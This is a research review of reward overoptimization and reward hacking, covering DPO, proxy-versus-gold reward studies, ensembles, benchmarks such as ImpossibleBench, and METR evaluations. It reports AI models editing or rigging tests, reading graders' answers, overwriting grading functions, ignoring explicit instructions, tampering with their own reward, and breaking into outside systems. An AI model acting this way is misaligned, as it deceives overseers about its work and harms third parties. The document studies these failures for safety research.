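Some methods adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the solution of the KL-penalized problem given earlier, in which each output's new probability π is proportional to its old probability π₀ times exp(*r*/λ). Rearranged, this gives

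*r* = λ ln(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. An engineer can therefore put λ ln(π/π₀) into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of *r* and train the policy to predict the judges' choices. The policy then acts as its own reward model, so there is no separate proxy to exploit.

Overoptimization still occurs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which differ in the loss they assign to a wrong prediction. They tried seven penalty strengths for each method and used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

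This win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter model usually did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so these results aren't evidence for the logarithmic form in particular.

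Rafailov and colleagues attribute the effect to the fact that the comparisons do not determine how much probability the policy gives to answers they omit. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The starting policy gives A and B the same probability, judges prefer each of them half the time, and no comparison includes C. The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that returns A and B 50% of the time each has the same loss as one that returns A and B 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time. In a small artificial environment, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

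A designer may not notice this from the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately the policy predicted preferences had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. Penalizing length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

### When the gold score levels off

Recent experiments with reinforcement learning have not always found a fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, borrow the economists' term "rent" for proxy reward that the gold score does not match, which is the discrepancy. They trained policies and proxies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from two model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The gold score was the average of two larger reward models. Their main measure is

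1 − (gain in gold score)/(gain in proxy score),

which is 0 if all the improvement is real, 1 if none of it is, and more than 1 if the gold score has fallen.

After 600 training steps, this measure was between 0.41 and 0.66, but the gold score had mostly levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which fits Gao's finding that a penalty works like early stopping. Their only direct evidence is an exploratory run with a weaker penalty, in which the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.007 in runs with stronger penalties.

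Behaviour can change greatly while the average stays flat. Wang and colleagues asked the policies factual questions, as well as questions about 300 invented things, including studies, laws and novels. Another language model labelled the answers.

| Policy | Proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
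| Qwen | None (start) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (start) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither proxy checked facts, but they rewarded different styles. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on it invented more of them. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to responses that seemed diligent, and policies trained on it explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. This reduced fabrication but made the policies nearly useless for simple factual questions. The gold score hardly reflected this because such questions were rare among the prompts used to measure it.

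The same experiment shows that optimization does not always amplify a proxy's flaws. Both proxies scored an answer about equally whether or not it repeated a user's mistaken suggestion, while the gold score was much lower for answers that did. Training did not make the policies noticeably more likely to repeat the suggestion, because the proxies did not reward doing so.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on models trained with rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

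### Combining reward models and auditing them

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make each mistake harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested such ensembles with a gold model and found that they reduced overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for training and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

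"Helping or Herding?" (Eisenstein et al., 2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue, and summarizing news without factual errors. This gave 25 reward models per size and task. Their accuracy on ordinary test data was nearly equal, with standard deviations of about one percentage point or less. But in the Reddit and dialogue tasks, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, and their rankings agreed less as reinforcement learning went on. Ordinary test accuracy therefore gave almost no indication of how differently the models would behave under optimization.

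Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models at a time by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Training on comparisons determines a model's scores only up to a constant, which can differ for each prompt, so they first had to give the scores a common zero by adding a small penalty during training that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

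Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. However, an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. Suppose one of five models gives a bad answer a score of 3 and the other four give it 0. The median is 0, so the answer loses its advantage. If all five give it 2, the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation are all 2. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote too much, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

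Separate pretraining also takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, such as one shared network with several outputs, or a single model made by averaging the parameters of several models. Given Eisenstein's results, reward models that share their pretraining are likely to share more of their mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tried an ensemble of two proxies from different families, using the lower of the two scores as the reward, and it did worse than a single proxy. Two judge models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the single proxy, and the answers became much longer. They used only two random seeds for the ensemble, so the result is weak evidence against ensembles in general, but it does show that combining proxies with different pretraining doesn't always help.

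They had more success with audits, in which a random share of answers receive their gold score as the reward, minus a penalty for any answer whose discrepancy is unusually large. Auditing 20% of answers raised the preference rate to 71.4%. Auditing 2% with a penalty ten times larger gave only 67.2%, and they think this is partly because rare, large penalties make the training signal erratic. Training on more comparisons also helped. In best-of-64 sampling, the share of the proxy gain that the gold score did not match fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

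### The gold standard is also a model

All the gold-model curves measure how far one model's scores diverge from another's. They show that optimizing against an imperfect proxy model can lower the gold model's score, and how this effect depends on the size of the proxy and its training data, but not at what point people would start to prefer the less optimized answers.

A riddle from Gao's experiment shows the difference: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000 draws, it was a muddled answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which had a higher gold score of 0.55.

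The resulting error could go in either direction. If the gold model makes the same mistakes as the proxy, its score will stay high while real quality falls, and the experiment will understate the harm. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their gold model and proxies all had the same architecture. But strong optimization can produce answers unlike any in the gold model's training data, so part of a measured fall in score may be the gold model's mistake. Coste and colleagues note that experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy, to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network to capture fully, but the larger model is still a network.

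Most of these experiments also use labels without noise, whereas people are inconsistent. Aouad and colleagues tested whether noise mattered by drawing labels at random with probabilities based on the gold scores, which reversed about a third of them. They still found slow growth with data, though the fit was slightly looser.

People's judgements can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The trick would win approval from the people giving the feedback, so a gold model trained on their judgements would also give it a high score.

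Using several evaluators helps only partly. Wang and colleagues' two gold models agreed on 91.4% of pairs, and their judge models from another family agreed with the gold score on about 86%. In an earlier experiment described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a set of human comparisons. When they optimized a policy against one model, both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved further from its starting point. The experiment used human data, but the second score still came from a model.

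Far fewer studies collect new human judgements of optimized answers, because these are expensive to gather, which is also why Gao and colleagues used a gold model. Rafailov and colleagues cite *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois and colleagues, as a study of overoptimization with users.

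## Experiments on agents rewarded by written rules and tests

A written rule costs almost nothing to apply, so researchers who reward an agent with a formula or a test avoid the expense of human judgement. In a simulation, researchers can also write the true objective themselves, as Karwowski and colleagues did, but some of the results then depend on the objective they chose.

### Nine flawed reward functions

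Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic experiment of this kind. They used reinforcement learning to train networks on four simulated tasks: driving cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one quantity with another that seemed to express the same goal, and one measured traffic speed on only part of the road.

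Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true score fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the fall was sudden and came with a change in behaviour, which they call a phase transition.

In one traffic task, the true objective was a short average journey time and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. This can raise the average speed while lengthening the average journey time, because a stopped car's speed is zero however long it waits, but every second of waiting adds to its journey time. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres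 per second and take 37 seconds to cover a kilometre. If it waits for five minutes first, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and take 33 seconds, while the waiting car takes 333 seconds. The average speed during the wait is then 28.6 metres per second instead of 27, but the average journey time is 48 seconds instead of 37.

Whether other cases count as failures depends more on the choice of true objective. In the epidemic task, the proxy counted health and the economy but left out the political consequences of restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the public may resent restrictions when it sees few signs of infection. In the insulin task, the proxy was medical risk and the true objective was the patient's expense. Pan and colleagues price an emergency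 visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks reduced the risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. A patient who could afford the extra insulin might well prefer this treatment, and for that patient the proxy would be the better objective.

The remaining four proxies did less harm. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Another Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, and longer training lowered the true score, but larger networks did not.

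Two further experiments made the agents more capable, one through finer control of the cars and the other through more infection testing in the epidemic. In both, the proxy score stayed about the same and the true score fell. The more capable agents apparently chose worse policies from among those that the proxy rated equally.

Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true score, even under the trained policies. The correlation was still informative, since the most strongly correlated pairs showed no reward hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, where it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

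Because Pan and colleagues planted every flaw themselves, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers' proxies fail.

### A formula for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, gave a language model a proxy that nobody would expect to work. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward that ignored whether the answer was right. It was

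1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length,

with each feature measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at 3. The training method drew eight responses to each question and made those that scored above the group's average more probable. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The next table gives the results on 320 new questions from 16 tasks.

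| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, counting no answer as wrong | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct among the answers given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Nearly all of the fall came from missing answers. Sahoo and Shenk describe this as strategic abstention, but they also give a simpler explanation, that responses were cut off before they reached the answer. The software stopped every response at 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the answer was supposed to come last. The proxy kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so responses grew until they filled it. The experiment can't show whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show which, but they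 leave that to future work.

The size of the harm also depends on how a missing answer is scored. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, the average score falls only from 0.10 to about 0.035, because the untrained model was barely better than chance. The rise in accuracy among the answers given is weak evidence because it comes from only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, that accuracy fell, with one of five answers correct.

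Sahoo and Shenk also offer a proof that never answering is the optimal response to such a proxy. The proof assumes that adding an answer does not change the citations, jargon or length, but on that assumption a long response scores the same with or without an answer. Long responses do score higher than short answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0, so a bonus for correctness would have to exceed about 2 points to make a short correct answer competitive.

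The researchers had built a separate score to detect responses that merely look expert, but they calculated it from the same three features. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1 and became nearly the same for every response, so it no longer distinguished good responses from bad ones. The study used one model, one random seed and one set of weights.

### Rules with their amendments removed

Laws and contracts, like reward functions, state thresholds and exceptions but only partly state their purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to score well under such rules would find their loopholes. They built 72 simulated settings. Of these, 32 used real regulations with later amendments removed, 20 used invented regulations with planted loopholes, and 20 moved the invented regulations into fictional worlds.

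The model, Qwen3-30B, read the rules and the scoring scheme and wrote a plan. It was not told to look for loopholes. A second language model translated the plan into a fixed set of actions, worked out the consequences from written instructions and calculated a score. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it, and later plans that broke this rule earned nothing.

Liu and colleagues then counted how many of the known loopholes each search method had found. Only reinforcement learning changed the model's parameters.

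| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations but not on the other two sets. Even without training, the model produced more than half of the real loopholes. News reports and policy documents had described these loopholes, so the model may have been recalling some of them. For example, one plan for buying cheap air tickets matched nine of the ten amendments for that setting by combining several known tricks, such as booking a flight to a more distant city and getting off at the connection.

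Memory may not explain everything. A model trained only on the real regulations later beat models trained directly on each of the other two sets by more than 15 percentage points, which suggests that it had learned something more general. That figure is probably too high because it comes from the best of several saved versions of the model.

Making the penalties in the scoring scheme 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. In three settings, KL penalties of various strengths left the average share at 67–73%, compared with 70% without a KL penalty. Sampling less randomly reduced it to 57%. Closing loopholes one at a time didn't stop the model from finding more in runs of 100 rounds, and some later plans satisfied the wording of a new rule while using the same trick.

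Human checkers agreed with the automatic judge on 93 of 100 matches between plans and amendments. The study counts the loopholes a model finds but does not measure how much damage they would do. Liu and colleagues present it as evidence of a mechanism in a simplified simulation.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

A program that passes its tests may be correct or may rely on a trick. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that a correct program fails, so any program that passes must rely on a trick.

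The researchers took tasks from two existing collections, LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has faults in real software projects. A language model altered the tests to contradict the written specification. A "one-off" change replaced one expected result, for instance requiring 5 where the specification implied 4. A "conflicting" change kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, so that no ordinary function could pass both. The researchers confirmed that the original correct solutions to the SWE-bench tasks failed the new tests. This left 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks of each type.

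The prompt told the model to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The model could therefore pass only by breaking the instructions, so the ideal pass rate was zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

The models used four kinds of tricks: editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, redefining the equality operator so that any comparison succeeded, and counting calls so that a function could return different results for the same input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods.

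Zhong and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

- **Wording.** On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% with a looser prompt and 1% with the strict one. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks the difference was only 66% against 54%.
- **Access to tests.** Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making them read-only preserved that performance and stopped the editing, but not the other tricks.
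- **A way to stop.** When models could report a faulty task and end the run, GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Repeated attempts.** Letting models resubmit after a failure raised the average rate from 33% to 38%, while their success on solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

Language models that read the records caught 86–89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one violation they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following the faulty test by citing compatibility with older software.

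The experiment involved no further training, so it measured a tendency the models already had. Because an honest attempt was certain to fail, the rates do not show how often the same models would game an ordinary task.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models on multi-step tasks, such as analysing a log file or training a small predictive model. Models could solve each task honestly, but each also had a shortcut. In one run, o3 found a file containing the grader's answers and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, saw that it did not open the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with made-up results. Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Closing the shortcuts reduced exploits by 88% without reducing success on the tasks. Thaman also cites a Palisade Research report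 that reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, showed similar gaming in a chess experiment.

### From gaming tests to other misbehaviour

According to Thaman, researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to game coding tasks during reinforcement learning could also deceive and commit sabotage in other evaluations. They also reported that some changes to training reduced this behavior.

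A follow-up by Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), *training a misaligned reward seeker*, used a larger model and 80 training environments that the researchers knew to be exploitable. The trained model attacked computer systems without permission in simulations and tampered with its own reward. The model never made such attacks before this training, so the training is a plausible cause. The trained model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when no misbehaviour would earn a high reward, so an ordinary check of its behaviour could miss the problem.

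The training environments were deliberately bad, so the experiment does not show how often normal training has this effect. Qi and colleagues consider the setup a plausible stand-in for training by a developer that had made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking. They recommend finding and fixing exploitable environments and monitoring training. To limit how far the habit spreads, they also recommend inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in that setting.

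### Whether greater capability makes it worse

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that reward hacking worsens as models improve, progressing from padded text to tampering with the tests. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, but this is a developer's account of its own experience, not a measurement.

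The most direct comparison for language models is in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested four pairs of models, each made up of a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model gamed the tasks more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The trained models also more often mentioned features of a task that made gaming possible.

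Other results are mixed, sometimes within the same study.

| Experiment | Result suggesting more gaming | Result suggesting otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Larger networks lowered the true score for five of nine proxies | They did not lower it for the other four |
| Zhong and colleagues | Models better at ordinary tasks generally passed more impossible ones | Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 passed fewer than the older, less capable Sonnet 3.7 |
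| Thaman | DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited 13.9% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 0.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not exploit at all |
| Liu and colleagues | A model with 30 billion parameters found the most real loopholes, 61.3% | A model with 4 billion found 51.9%, and one with 26 billion only 46.9% |

The two DeepSeek models in Thaman's comparison have the same architecture and initial training. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example responses and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, but this later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, draws no conclusion about a general effect of scale from rates like these, because models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

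Part of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. A more capable model can find more exploits, but whether it uses them depends on its training. Pan and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of capability, because they changed the size of the network while keeping the reward fixed. When Zhong and colleagues compared successive Claude models, their results also reflected whatever Anthropic had done between models to discourage gaming. The evidence is consistent with greater capability raising the risk of gaming when a flawed reward stays the same, and with better training sometimes outweighing that effect.

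The difficulty of the task has a similarly mixed effect. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had more on harder versions. The results likely differ because harder tasks in Thaman's experiment make solving them honestly less attractive, while in *ImpossibleBench* honest attempts always fail and simpler programs are easier to rig. A low exploit rate on standard tasks is therefore only weak evidence of a low rate on harder ones.

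### A flawed objective or a disregarded instruction

An agent can fail because its objective omits what the designers want, or because it disregards their explicit instructions. The networks in Pan's experiment failed in the first way. They received observations and a reward, and the traffic network had no instruction that journey time mattered.

The failures of language models, which receive instructions in words, are harder to classify. The output of Sahoo and Shenk's model lacked the answer that its prompt required, but the length limit may have cut it off. Liu's model was following its prompt when it sought a high score. When the researchers asked it to review its own loophole strategies, it identified only 37% as exploitative. Recognizing the problem afterwards in those cases does not show that it had considered the rule's purpose while planning.

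In Thaman's experiment, 72% of the exploits came with a written rationale. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, described its empty model file as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time. Such reasoning shows that the shortcut was planned. But the prompt did not mention cheating or forbid reading the grader's files, so it is often unclear whether the model recognized that the shortcut was unwelcome.

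*ImpossibleBench* provides better evidence because its strict prompt stated which source had priority and what to do about a faulty test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test's requirement despite an instruction in capital letters not to modify the tests, and added a comment defending the change. Under the looser prompts, a model could reasonably have assumed that the user wanted the tests to pass. GPT-5's gaming rate on LiveCodeBench fell from 92% to 1% under the strict prompt, which suggests that much of its gaming there depended on this uncertainty. Its 54% rate on SWE-bench under strict instructions is harder to excuse. The rate fell to 9% when GPT-5 had the option to report faulty tasks, so it could apparently detect most of the conflicts, although the option may have prompted it to look for them. Some of the remaining passes may be misunderstandings, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge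 for the compatibility argument.

The clearest case is in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. They told the model it was not permitted to attack anything outside the simulated exercise, but it attacked outside systems even after describing them as real.

Clearer instructions can help when the original ones were incomplete or ambiguous, as the change in GPT-5's behaviour shows. They are less likely to help a model that was rewarded in training for passing tests regardless of the instructions. Such a model disregards a clear request because its training rewarded a flawed proxy, and correcting this means changing what training rewards.

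## Evidence from case reports, deployed products and benchmarks

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers either wrote a proxy they knew was flawed or planted a loophole for the system to find. Developers have also run into failures that nobody planned. Records of these failures are closer to ordinary practice but harder to interpret, because they include only the failures someone noticed, and there is often nothing to compare them with.

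### The boat race and other case reports

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the developers assumed that the score would reflect the goal, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

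The boat earned more points by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, so a better training algorithm would not have sent it to the finish line. Anyone who looked only at the benchmark scores would have recorded a success.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the failure to poor reward shaping. Reward shaping means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal as well as for reaching it. A target that reappears rewards the boat again on every lap. The designers could have avoided this by rewarding the boat for increases in its distance from the start along the route and penalizing it equally for decreases. A boat that sails in a circle ends where it began, so its gains and losses would cancel, at least if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

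Krakovna and colleagues describe other cases with different causes. In one, designers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a bug in the simulator let a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the second case is relevant outside simulators because the designers had made a false assumption about the environment. The designers of a traffic management system could make a similar one, they say, by assuming that the routing software has no security holes.

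This also happens in systems that aren't agents. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study in which Zech and colleagues trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest scans. The classifiers learned to recognize scans from hospitals with high pneumonia rates, which helped on familiar data, but they did much worse on scans from elsewhere.

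One well-documented case of this kind is enough to show that a particular proxy had a gap and that an ordinary training algorithm found it, but more evidence is needed to determine whether such gaps are common.

### Why a list of failures gives no rate

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps the best-known collection of these cases. She started it in April 2018 with 30 examples, drawing on several earlier lists, and invited people to submit more through an online form. She checks that each submission shows behaviour that clearly exploits the objective, rather than just a poor solution. By April 2020 the list held around 60 examples.

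The list of sixty failures can't give a failure rate, because nobody recorded whether they came from a few hundred training projects or a few hundred thousand. It is also not a representative sample of failures, because someone had to notice each behaviour, find it odd enough to write down, and send it in. A burning boat going in circles is likely to be reported, while a policy that ends up 3% worse than it was halfway through training is not. Small drops were the most common kind in Karwowski's simulations, and a collection of memorable cases would miss nearly all of them. A reader who treats the list as typical may therefore overestimate how often training goes badly wrong and underestimate how often it goes slightly wrong.

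The list is better evidence of how varied the loopholes are. With hindsight, a designer could close any one of them by adding a condition to the reward. For the Lego task, the reward could require the red block to be upright and directly above the blue one. But dozens of designers working on unrelated tasks each overlooked something different, so a little more care probably would not have caught everything.

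Proxies that work attract less attention, because a system that does what its designers wanted is rarely worth a report. OpenAI's account of the boat race says that imperfect proxies often work well but gives no examples. Krakovna and colleagues describe a success, a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. AlphaGo's search for a high score was as inventive as the one in the boat race, but it produced the result its designers wanted.

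AlphaGo's objective, however, was unusually easy to specify. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so the reward and the true objective were almost the same. The case shows that strong optimization is harmless when the objective is right, but we can learn little from it about proxies that only approximate what people want.

### Frontier models under evaluation

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, began regularly seeing models game its tests in early 2025. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The program it wrote searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the step the scorer needed to time it, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3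 overwrote the function that graded its work so that it always reported success.

Unlike Krakovna's list, METR's figures come from a known number of runs, and they suggest that the rate of gaming on one set of tasks is a poor guide to the rate on another. An early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, gaming was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30% of runs, and on one of these tasks o3 eventually gamed every run. METR thinks this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used different supporting software.

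The rates also depend on what METR detected. For RE-Bench, it inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. Many HCAST tasks only record success or failure, so METR used another language model to flag suspicious runs, which people then reviewed. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases, the language model found two more, and the inspection of high scores found one other.

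These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many cases both methods missed. The language model found two of the three cases that inspecting high scores had turned up. If it found two-thirds of all cases, and it found four in total, then there were about six, one more than the five METR knew about. The sample is tiny, and the calculation assumes that the two methods miss cases independently. If both tend to miss subtle cases, the true number is higher. METR says its counts may be significant underestimates.

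Some behaviour is also hard to classify. In one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from a file that did not exist. METR counted this as gaming because training might have instilled the habit, but acknowledged that trying to read nonexistent answers may not be cheating.

METR also tested whether o3 was misunderstanding its instructions. After o3 produced the plan for the graphics program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 said no every time. On another task, o3 planned to game the task in 80% of runs. Asking it not to cheat left the rate at 80%, asking it not to "reward hack" lowered the rate to 70%, and telling it to use only methods that the designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%. With 20 runs for each wording, these differences could easily be chance, but a large fall like the one GPT-5 showed on short programming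 problems would have been visible. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who gamed a task in a similar way. They had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

o3 receives no reward from METR's scores, so these runs do not show optimization in progress. METR infers that o3 learned to game tests during training, where doing so earned reward, and kept doing it in the evaluations. This is plausible because the evaluation tasks probably resemble the training tasks, but METR did not observe the training.

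### When gaming spoils the measurement

A test score is itself a proxy, and METR uses its scores to estimate how capable a model is. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated.

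| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How evaluators count cheating can change the result substantially. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four runs are left out. The 30% figure is right if the model could not have solved any of the four without cheating, and the 70% figure is right if it could have solved them all. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but it removes the tasks the model cheated on, which may well be the hardest. For Sol, this left METR without data for several of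 the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

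METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, apparently in large part to work out how the test's scorer worked.

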